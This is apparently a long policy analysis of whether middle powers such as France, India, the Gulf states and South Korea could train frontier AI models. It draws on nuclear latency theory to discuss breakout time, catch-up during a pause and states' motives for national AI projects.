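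A more basic limitation here is that the model assumes a large American technology company pays from its own cash and earns the same revenue wherever it builds. Its ranking therefore mainly shows where such a company would want to build. A national programme would face the same queues for electricity, but it would also have to raise money and find customers.

In 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

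### France, India and Israel

*The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts more than 170 AI projects by governments outside the United States and China. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. According to CNAS's April figures, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States or China. None of the national models described below was among them.

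France probably has the strongest developer of any middle power. Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Those chips would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. The company has announced a data centre near Paris whose first phase, with 18,000 Blackwell chips, could perform that many in about two months. The government has identified twelve sites with land permits in place and four more beside power stations, so finding sites is not the main difficulty.

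France's constraint is money. The €109 billion of AI investment that the French government has announced is close to the price of a 2030 frontier cluster, but it is spread across the entire sector, and outside investors will own much of what they fund. One joint venture worth over $30 billion depends on MGX, an Emirati investment fund. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale projects at best to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. France could plausibly train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP by 2030 if Mistral had most of one large site to itself. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with about 100,000 chips each, would be about the right size, but France would have to share them.

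India has eleven national projects, the most of any country on CNAS's (2026) list. Its government offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 chips at subsidised prices. If these were all H100s in one building, they could perform 10^26 operations in 76 days, but they are of mixed types and spread over many providers. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, India presented two domestic models, Sarvam and Param2. Sarvam is for Indian languages, in uses such as health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's aim as useful deployment rather than parity with the leaders.

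India's main constraint is capital for chips, followed by slow construction. The country generates about 1,900 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as all the Gulf states combined, but the company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai after buying the land. If India could build as fast as the Emirates, the Carnegie model would rank it above the United States. Most of the investors would be foreign, however, and India has encouraged them with a twenty-year tax holiday.

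Israel, by contrast, has plenty of researchers but very little compute. Nvidia designs much of its networking equipment there, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs has trained its own Jamba models since 2024. Yet one of Israel's main AI clusters, which the foreign cloud company Nebius opened in 2025, has about 4,000 Blackwell chips. It would take roughly 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, a tenth of what a 100,000-chip cluster does in the same time. Chatham House reports that Israel's national programme has "AI superpower" ambitions and a strong military emphasis, including robotics and autonomous warfare. Those uses require good specialised systems more than a giant general model. A 2030 frontier cluster would cost about a fifth of Israel's annual output, so the country's economy is too small to build one.

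### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates is the only middle power planning a single site large enough for a frontier run in 2030. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and for imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those were Blackwell chips, one year's supply could perform 10^27 operations in just over three weeks. The estimated build time is 22 months, partly because the state owns the utilities and can tell them to put AI first. That estimate leaves out the effects of the war with Iran.

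The problem for the Emirates is control of the campus, since American companies are central to it and its first large tenant is OpenAI's Stargate project. In November 2025, the United States approved up to 35,000 top-end Blackwell chips for the Emirati company G42. That is enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days, but not enough to perform 10^27 in nine months. In return for access, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China.

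The Emirates' own models have also fallen further behind the frontier. In September 2023 the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations and was then one of the largest models that anyone could download. The institute's Falcon models of 2024 and 2025 were much smaller. The Emirates could thus host a frontier run in 2030 and still be unable to carry one out against American wishes. Money is not the obstacle, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the country's AI investment since early 2024 at about $148 billion, at home and abroad.

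Saudi Arabia is following the same path but is further behind. Its state company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data centres. With current chips, these could hold perhaps two or three million H100-equivalents, more than enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP but far too few for 10^29. The version of HUMAIN's best-known model, the Arabic-language ALLaM, that launched in August 2025 had 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and frontier models are many times larger. HUMAIN's November 2025 chip approval was the same size as G42's. Woodward and Rogoyski list both American control and Saudi Arabia's possible failure to carry out its plans as risks. The second seems a fair concern, since most of the programme is still only planned.

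### South Korea, Britain, Japan and Canada

South Korea may have the best mix of industry and expertise. Its companies make much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips, though the processors come from American designers and Taiwanese factories. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index ranks the country third by number of notable models, which doesn't measure how good its best model is. LG's K-EXAONE came first in the government's January 2026 evaluation of national models.

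Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating in South Korea. That should change, because Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to the government and four Korean companies. Together, the chips would match about 650,000 H100s and could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about six weeks. If the chips were split among the five buyers, the same run would take each of them at least several months, and perhaps most of a year. The main constraint is the electricity grid. More than half of recent power upgrades have run late, and one transmission line to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule. If the government pooled the chips and gave one site priority for electricity, South Korea could complete a run of this size before 2030, with fewer foreign parties handling the equipment than in Abu Dhabi.

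Britain has exceptional AI researchers, but many of them work for Google DeepMind, whose American parent owns the models and the chips. A national project would have to hire them away and then wait for a grid connection, which takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. The government hopes its new "AI Growth Zones" will shorten the wait.

Japan and the Emirates account for over two-thirds of the national AI investment that governments have disclosed. Japan has chosen to fund a domestic fallback rather than a competitor to frontier models. NTT's tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025, is small enough to run on a single chip. Canada has cheap hydroelectric power, fast construction and a serious developer, Cohere, which released Command A in March 2025. But Cohere has concentrated on efficient models for businesses, and nobody has offered it the tens of billions of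 dollars it would need to compete at the frontier.

### Can a state take a cheaper route?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski agree, and argue that a determined state "can always build last year's model". They think money alone cannot buy the know-how the leading laboratories have accumulated.

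One reason for optimism is that matching last year's model takes less and less compute. Egan reports that improved methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. Matching a model that took 10^27 operations to train in late 2026 would take about 1.6 × 10^25 in late 2030, which 100,000 H100s could perform in under five days. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of using models at a given level of performance has also fallen, by about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

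The same figures give a rough idea of how far behind an entrant would be. Suppose the leaders' runs grow from 10^27 operations in late 2026 to 10^29 in late 2030, and an entrant can manage only 10^27 in 2030. If it used the leaders' latest methods, its run would be as effective as a run 64 times larger in 2026. Its model would be about as good as the leaders' models of late 2028, so having a hundredth of their compute would put it about two years behind.

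A middle power would need the leaders' methods as well as chips to train a frontier model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite pretraining on more data than any earlier model, was not clearly better than smaller rivals, and some observers blame inferior methods. That is encouraging for a state with few chips, since size alone does not guarantee a better model. But the rivals found their methods by running many experiments, which also need chips. The leading laboratories' advantage would grow if AI systems took over their research.

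Methods do leak, however. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. According to Egan, many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, possibly by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). Chatham House recommends that middle powers explore distillation and smaller models. But copying a capable model requires access to it, which its owner can restrict.

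A state can also skip most of the training by adapting an open model. Of forty government-backed model projects that disclose their approach, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts nineteen that build on an existing open model, seventeen that start from scratch and four that do both. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million dollars. The result can be very capable, since the open models available include Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

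British and American government testers found that K3 still trailed the best closed models at cyberattack. In 41 tasks that required working attacks on a browser component, K3 never gained full control, while those models did so in about twenty. K3 did once complete a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. A government that downloads K3 keeps that ability whatever Beijing or Washington later decides. But the government does not learn how to make the next version, and Moonshot has no obligation to release one.

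## Latent capability: states that could build but have not

A country with enough chips, power and engineers may decide not to train a frontier model but keep the option of doing so later. Strategists call this latency, the ability to build a weapon, or in this case a model, fairly quickly without having done so. The country's breakout time is how long it would take to build one after deciding to. Political scientists have studied nuclear latency for decades, and in May 2026 two policy analysts proposed a version of it for AI in Europe.

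### Japan and the nuclear threshold

The usual test of nuclear latency is whether a country can make the explosive material for a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, call a state latent if it has a working plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. They count 32 states that have had such a plant at some time, compared with ten that have obtained nuclear weapons.

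Analysts focus on enrichment and reprocessing plants because they take the longest to build. Countries have needed about six years on average to get either technology working, and ten to produce significant quantities of material. Eighteen countries have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and only seven have succeeded. These figures come from *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of Matthew Fuhrmann's 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*.

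A state with a short breakout time is called a threshold state. Japan, the standard example, has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections, and no credible analyst thinks it has a bomb. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could build a crude bomb within a year. Other estimates range from under six months to two years.

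Latency affects other countries only if they notice it. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina. But Argentina was working on enrichment, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. Other governments worried about Argentina, but there is no sign that they worried about Belgium.

### How an unbuilt weapon might deter

Fuhrmann describes three ways a country could gain from a bomb it does not have. In deterrence by proliferation, it threatens to build one if others mistreat it. Spain tried this on a friendly government, the United States, in 1973, when it showed Henry Kissinger a study suggesting that Spain could build a bomb quickly. In deterrence by delayed attack, the country threatens that if war starts, it will build a bomb and use it. Deterrence by doubt relies on the attacker's uncertainty about whether the bomb already exists.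 Before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that the country might have a bomb, though it did not.

The obvious weakness of latent deterrence is delay. An attacker may win the war, or destroy the plants needed to make a bomb, before one is ready. In 1939, for example, Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month. An attacking leader may also care little about a penalty that a successor will face. Building a bomb would also cost the latent country money and expose it to sanctions, so others may doubt that it would do so over a minor dispute. Worse, its preparations may provoke the attack they were meant to prevent.

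*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that latent deterrence can work only if rivals know that the country can make bomb material and the dispute matters enough to make a breakout believable. For deterrence by proliferation, rivals must also believe that the country will stay non-nuclear if they leave it alone. The weaker state therefore has to provide the assurance that usually comes from the stronger one.

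### What the record shows

The statistical studies disagree about whether latency protects a country. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants in 31 latent countries from 1939 to 2012. They found that latent states were less likely than others to become targets in military disputes. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark used a different design to study violent disputes and found no protective effect. They also found that latent states were more likely to attract American sanctions and to start disputes, and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

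The studies disagree partly because they counted different things as disputes. Both also averaged over countries as different as Japan and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Fuhrmann's book separates them by whether their programmes were restrained. He calls a programme unrestrained if the leadership has decided to build the bomb, gives it high priority with broad domestic support and does not intend to turn back. He summarises his statistics and twenty case studies in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025). They link having sensitive plants and showing restraint to fewer crises, more American troops stationed with allies, and a lower risk that adversaries will arm. Countries with the same plants but an unrestrained programme had less reliable deterrence and a greater risk of preventive attack.

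This reconciliation is plausible, but the classification depends on leaders' intentions, which historians know better than rivals did at the time. Hindsight may also bias the classification, because a country that came under attack is easier to remember as one that was racing for the bomb.

Iran is the hardest recent case for the view that latency is enough. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology to succeed but that American and Israeli officials did not believe it would show restraint. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme that June. The attack fits both his view and that of Mehta and Whitlark, who had expected latency to do Iran's security more harm than good. It may not have solved the attackers' problem. In *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, Sukin and Mukherjee report two regional specialists' view that the attacks made Tehran feel more vulnerable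 and weakened political resistance to building a bomb.

Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a country trying to win concessions, rather than avoid attack, can be too close to a bomb as well as too far from one. Nobody believes its threat to build if it is far away, or its promise to stop if it is very close. He argues that its bargaining position is best at roughly the point where it becomes able to produce bomb material, and tests this on Japan, South Korea and North Korea. Japanese officials threatened to keep their civilian programme free of restrictions while they pressed Washington to return Okinawa. North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received energy aid.

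Fuhrmann disagrees about the upper limit. He thinks being closer to a bomb helps as long as the country can still reassure others, which treaty membership and inspections let it do. Japan's history supports his view, since the country has been close for decades without alarming Washington. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), he still ranks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as the countries best placed to benefit.

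Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found that countries with openly declared, laboratory-scale plants received more cooperative approaches from the United States. Washington may have been offering cooperation in return for restraint, or countries already on good terms with Washington may have felt free to build such plants. By contrast, Washington opposed South Korea's plans for a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, and the American ambassador wanted to warn Seoul that the whole security relationship was at stake.

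This evidence comes from about thirty countries, and it suggests that latency gives a state little leverage unless its promise of restraint is believable. The leverage also depends on the other side objecting to what the state could build. As Fuhrmann points out, a Japanese threat to go nuclear would lose its force if Washington welcomed a Japanese bomb.

### AI latency for Europe

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, applied the idea to AI. They reject two more familiar policies. A fully European set of chips, cloud services and software would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade. Concentrating on the adoption of other countries' AI would be cheaper but would leave Europe with no fallback if it lost access. They propose that Europe instead maintain the ability to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, with Japan's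 nuclear industry as the precedent. The plan has five elements:

1. A permanent laboratory that distils and adapts leading open models. The example is Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which builds on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
2. Shared datasets, and enough compute on European soil to train a serious model.
3. A workforce that knows every stage of making a model, from preparing data to testing for safety.
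4. Governments that buy some open-source systems and practise switching from one supplier to another.
5. An agreement on what counts as a crisis, so that members start building at once.

Agreement on what counts as a crisis is probably the hardest to get. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest that sudden export restrictions, diverging regulations or a loss of access that affects critical sectors could qualify. They want an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's commitment to collective defence. They would begin with a coalition of willing countries, because waiting for all of Europe has failed before. Each member would bring a national centre of expertise, such as Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain.

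Washington's temporary restriction on Mythos, about a month after the proposal was published, shows how hard it would be to define a trigger for activating the plan. Governments that act too readily pay for an emergency model they soon stop needing, but if they wait to see whether the restriction lasts, they lose the weeks when the plan is most useful.

The nuclear comparison is also inexact. Japan's latency matters to China because Japan might build nuclear weapons. Europe's latent AI capability would matter mainly because it could replace access Europe had lost, much like an emergency oil reserve. It might still provide a little deterrence by denial, since cutting off a customer achieves less when the customer has a substitute. Ward-Jackson and McBride mention deterrence as a benefit, but nearly all of their proposal concerns resilience.

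AI latency is in one respect easier to act on than nuclear latency. A government can put a reserve model into service, withdraw it and try again next year without breaking any treaty, whereas a country can break out with a nuclear weapon only once and violates a treaty or a strong norm when it does.

The plan depends on things Europe would have to obtain before the crisis. Export restrictions severe enough to trigger it might also stop chip deliveries, so the compute has to be in place already. Switching to an open model is quick only while someone abroad keeps releasing good ones.

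### Breakout time when the target moves

A nuclear bomb needs roughly the same amount of plutonium in any decade, so a country that has the material can keep its breakout time steady with little effort. In AI, breakout time depends on whether the country wants to match the newest models or reach a fixed level of capability.

A country with 100,000 H100 chips can perform a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the compute used in frontier runs grows fourfold a year, the same chips would need 116 days to match a frontier run a year later and 464 days the year after. At the fivefold rate Epoch AI has measured (90 percent interval of four to six), those runs would take 145 and 725 days.

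These are close to what has happened. The fivefold trend puts the frontier at about 10^26 operations in mid-2024, when such a country could have matched it in a month. The time needed would have passed the nine-month limit on sensible training runs about seventeen months later and reached two years by mid-2026.

To keep its breakout time at 29 days, the country would have to multiply its compute by five every year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the country's share of the world's new chips would have to double annually. It would therefore have to spend almost as much to stay latent at the frontier as to compete there.

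Breakout time to a fixed capability shrinks as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, a breakout time of 29 days falls to about 10 days after one year and about 3 days after two.

| What the country wants to match | Yearly change in compute needed | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest models | Grows 4-fold | 29 days | 116 days | 464 days |
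| The newest models | Grows 5-fold | 29 days | 145 days | 725 days |
| A fixed capability | Falls 3-fold | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| A fixed capability | Falls 10-fold | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| A fixed capability | Falls 20-fold | 29 days | 35 hours | Under 2 hours |

Nobody knows which of the last three rows is closest to the truth. The threefold figure is equivalent to the eight-month halving time that Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from 231 models, with a range of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of using open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

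Newer estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, compares training compute with scores on a broad index of capability. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, an entrant with a hundredth of the leaders' compute in 2030 would be about thirteen months behind them instead of about two years.

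A latent country may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and finds that the gain depends on the scale of training. A country with a small cluster may therefore gain less than the average. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Companies publish their designs more freely than their data, so this kind of progress should be harder to copy.

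Kyle Dotterrer, an American army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in March 2026, is more confident that progress spreads. He argues that enriched uranium can be physically kept from a country, whereas AI methods circulate openly and chips are sold commercially. He estimates that open models are only three months behind the best. His argument is persuasive about methods but less so about chips for middle powers, since G42 and HUMAIN needed American permission to get theirs.

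At the faster rates, computing takes up almost none of the total time. The rest goes to assembling the staff, preparing the data, testing the result and, if necessary, constructing the building. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve. Most middle powers build far more slowly. A country with chips in a warehouse therefore has much less latent capability than one whose chips are already running.

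### Catching up during a pause

If the leading countries agreed to stop, the frontier would become a fixed target, and the lower half of the table would apply to everyone still trying to reach it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the effect for two rivals. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. In the simplest version, with research at a constant speed, it catches a leader that has stopped after:

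catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and d is the share of the gap that borrowed methods close each month. Borrowing slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to borrow. In Gan's main example, borrowing initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

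He then supposes that both countries obey a pause for a while before the follower secretly resumes. The gap looks the same because neither has advanced, but both have kept installing chips. Compute doubles every six months, while research capacity doubles only every year because of diminishing returns. A follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.7. So the visible gap is a poor guide to how long the leader has to respond.

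The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers, because Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a published scenario and calls the calibration illustrative. A follower that passes a paused leader can also still lose the race. When the follower breaks a 36-month pause at the outset, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's final level of capability first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

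Gan's follower is a serious rival, and a middle power would have much less research of its own. If it relied on borrowing alone, the formula implies that it would close half the gap in about six and a half months and never quite close the rest. It could not win a race this way, but it might get a "good enough" model or a dangerous cyber capability.

Finke considers a similar case in which China and the NATO countries cap the size of training runs, and a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the cap. He recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, so they could resume larger runs before the newcomer finished its data centre. Under such an agreement, a latent middle power could matter more than it does while the leaders are racing.

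### What rivals could see, and how they might react

A rival could not determine a country's breakout time by counting its chips, because the same chips can be used to train models or to run them for users. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute to improve its models, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. A country that uses its chips to run models for hospitals and tax offices could therefore switch them to training without new construction. Epoch AI's outside estimates of how developers use their compute cover only five of the largest companies, and an observer would have much less information about a government cluster in Seoul or Abu Dhabi.

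Enrichment plants can supply either power stations or bombs. But a nuclear weapons programme also includes activities with no civilian purpose, such as work on explosives or preparing a test site, and a country can show restraint by avoiding them. AI has no obvious equivalent. The same engineers, code and chips can produce a modest national model or a frontier one, and the main difference is the size of the training run. A government that wanted to reassure others would probably have to declare its largest runs and let outsiders verify what it declared.

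Without that, rivals may be tempted to act early. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered preventive attacks on another country's nuclear plants. For now, a latent AI power is less alarming than a latent nuclear power because it starts well behind the leaders.

Reassurance gets harder over time, however. Japan has stayed about a year from a bomb for decades, and its neighbours have had time to get used to it. A country that wants to stay a month from the AI frontier must keep buying chips on a scale that looks like preparation for a breakout. If it stops buying, it falls behind the leaders, but improving methods still bring it closer to any fixed level of dangerous capability. A promise not to add chips would therefore reassure its rivals less each year, and a limit meant to keep its breakout time steady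 would have to tighten as training became more efficient.

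## Why a state would want its own frontier model

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons in the 1960s did not want them, so forecasting which states will build frontier AI models requires considering their motives as well as their access to chips. Political scientists have argued for decades about why states wanted nuclear weapons, and their theories lead to different predictions about national AI projects.

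### Three models of the demand for a bomb

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, disputed the common view that states build the bomb when a foreign threat leaves them no alternative. He compared this "security model" with two others, one based on domestic politics and one on norms.

In the security model, no higher authority protects states, so a state whose rival gets the bomb must build one too or find an ally that has one. Each new bomb then gives another state a reason to build its own. The Soviet Union armed against the United States, China against the United States and later the Soviet Union as well, India against China, and Pakistan against India. If the model is right, Washington should keep its nuclear guarantees believable, including the threat to use nuclear weapons first, so that its allies need no bombs of their own, though this could only slow the spread.

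Sagan questioned the evidence that states build nuclear weapons for security. Leaders who build a bomb have every reason to claim that the nation needed it, and historians who know that a state built one can nearly always find a threat that came shortly before.

Sagan's main case for the domestic politics model is India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, and American intelligence soon judged that India could test one within about three years. Indian officials argued over whether to build a bomb, and the country neither rushed to test one nor consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. His successor opposed the project and stopped the preparations, but died in 1971. The scientists who wanted a bomb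 then lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and she approved the test of May 1974. The defence minister heard of the final decision ten days before the test, and nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would affect their war plans. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike at the time, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. She never explained her decision, so Sagan admits that he cannot prove her motive.

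If domestic interests drive a programme, outsiders should try to strengthen its opponents at home. Sagan suggests deducting the cost of suspect research from international loans, publicising honest estimates of what a bomb costs, and finding other work for weapons scientists.

In the norms model, a weapon is a symbol, like the national airlines that poor countries run because they think a modern state should have one. Sagan's example is France, whose leaders valued the bomb as a mark of a great power and started their programme before the 1956 Suez crisis that supposedly made it necessary. The meaning of the symbol can change. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. By then the latest states seeking nuclear weapons were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and many Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons would do more for their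 country's standing than keeping them. Western governments also offered money and threatened economic penalties, which they could coordinate more easily because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already existed.

The norms model implies a policy of making the bomb less prestigious and offering status in other ways. Sagan suggested giving Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council on condition that they stayed non-nuclear. This policy can conflict with policies based on the security model. An American threat to use nuclear weapons first may reassure a frightened ally, but it also suggests to everyone else that great powers need nuclear weapons.

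Sagan accepted that security explains the largest number of cases. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a recent reply to him, goes further, arguing that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. That may well be true, but it makes the security model harder to test, since almost any motive can then count as security.

### Who governs, and who could stop them

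In *Author's Response*, Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, restates the argument of her book *Nuclear Logics* that leaders' interest in the bomb depends on how they stay in power. Leaders whose support depends on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would endanger both. Leaders who rely on self-sufficiency, state industry and nationalism have less to lose. Taiwan faced a threat of invasion and doubted American protection, yet it readily gave way when Washington told it to stop its nuclear work. Solingen argues that it did so because its rulers depended on exports and foreign capital.

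Her theory does not explain why several inward-looking governments, such as Egypt's and Libya's, never built a bomb. It also gives nearly the opposite result when applied to AI, because a bomb would have put Taiwan's exports at risk, whereas a good AI model may itself be an export. Outward-looking governments therefore have a reason to build one, though they will probably look for foreign partners and try to keep them.

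In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans looks instead at individual leaders, in France, Australia, Argentina and India. He found that the few who definitely wanted the bomb were what he calls oppositional nationalists. They saw their nation as naturally at odds with a foreign enemy and as at least that enemy's equal. The resulting fear and pride made the bomb feel necessary. Most leaders lack this combination, which Hymans thinks is why so many states that could have built the bomb didn't, even before the Non-Proliferation Treaty had much effect.

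Hymans's argument depends on the bomb being a revolutionary step that a leader takes only with great conviction. But a government can drift into an AI programme one research grant or chip order at a time. So if he is right about the bomb, many more states should start AI programmes than started nuclear ones.

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, defend the security explanation but add the reactions of other states. In their theory, a state acquires the bomb only if it meets two conditions:

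- **Willingness:** the bomb would improve the state's security by more than the programme costs.
- **Opportunity:** attacking the programme would cost the state's enemies more than living with the bomb.

A reliable ally makes a state less willing to build the bomb, because the state needs it less. But any powerful ally also gives the state more opportunity to build it, because attacking the programme becomes more dangerous. A state's own military strength has the same two effects. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state gets the bomb only if it faces a grave threat and either is strong compared with its enemies or has a powerful ally it does not fully trust. They find no case of a weak state getting the bomb without a protector.

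For AI, distrust of an ally is the more relevant reason for a state to want its own frontier model. The United States protects South Korea, Israel and the Gulf monarchies, but they cannot be sure of keeping access to its best models. American protection also makes it riskier for anyone else to attack their data centres.

### What each motive predicts about AI

| Main motive | When the project should start or grow | Who should benefit | What it should produce |
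|---|---|---|---|
| Security | After a threat or a loss of access | Armed forces and intelligence services | Models for sensitive uses that no outsider can switch off |
| Domestic politics | When its supporters gain influence | Favoured firms, ministries and regions | Many projects, shared among supporters |
| Prestige | Around summits and rivals' launches | The leaders who announce it | Headlines and national-language models, with less concern for capability |
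| Economic return | When AI looks profitable | Investors, exporters and users | Whatever earns or saves the most, perhaps with foreign models |

The economic motive has no close nuclear counterpart. South African mining companies hoped to use nuclear explosives in their work, but no country has relied on nuclear weapons for its income.

A government may want a national-language model as a symbol, but people who speak Tamil or Arabic also need software that understands them. The symbolic motive is more likely if the government insists on training a model from scratch when an adapted foreign one would do the same job. Even then, the government may have a good reason not to trust the foreign model.

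### India

The public evidence is fullest for India, and some of it closely fits the security prediction. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the Indian government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the loss of access in June 2026. In November, officials said the government might ask critical departments, particularly in defence and aerospace, to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The government has also asked defence bodies developing their own isolated models to consider using those from the IndiaAI Mission, its national programme.

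The government was already funding Indian models before the cut-off now used to justify them. It approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, more than two years earlier. France had likewise started on its bomb before Suez. Indian officials may have foreseen such a cut-off, but the event itself can explain only why the programme is growing and turning towards defence, not why it began.

The budget also looks too small and too thinly spread for a rush for security. The mission has 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.1 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate, or roughly 1 percent of the price of a frontier cluster in 2030. The government has divided its support among twenty models from twelve start-ups. *IndiaAI Mission* (ANI, 2026) lists twelve large language models and eight small ones, along with 58 centres of excellence across the states.

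Together, 237 projects have received 9.3 million chip-hours of subsidised computing. If all of those were on H100s, they would amount to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of California's threshold for a single frontier model. The total may leave out chips allotted separately to the model developers. The domestic politics model predicts that the money would be spread over this many firms and states, but a government that does not know which approach will work also has reason to back several.

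Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan for the state to take a small share of the company in return for subsidised computing. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the share would be worth $15–30 million. Taking a stake, as an investor would, makes the programme look a little less like a gift to a favoured firm.

India's announcements about its models appeal to prestige. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that when a start-up launched the Chariot-1 models in November, the official statement presented them as strengthening the country's "indigenous" capabilities. An August ANI report on the mission's progress mentions India's third place worldwide on a Stanford index of AI competitiveness. One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent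 of the capacity of leading frontier models, but the article gives no measure for this. Sarvam's largest model has 105 billion parameters, less than 4 percent as many as the open Chinese model Kimi K3.

India could get a more capable model for less money by adapting K3 than by building its own. But an Indian defence ministry is unlikely to want a Chinese model, so security may explain the choice of a weaker domestic one as much as pride does. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the ruling party's youth wing, appealed to both after the June cut-off. Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) reports his argument that a country of India's "civilisational weight and geostrategic position" had no alternative to building its own AI. This resembles Hymans's mixture of fear and pride, though Surya does not make the decisions.

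*Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a fund of $5 billion a year, more than four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Others in the debate over the shutdown wanted India to use open-source models instead. Losing access to a foreign model gives a country a reason to want a fallback, but not necessarily a frontier model of its own.

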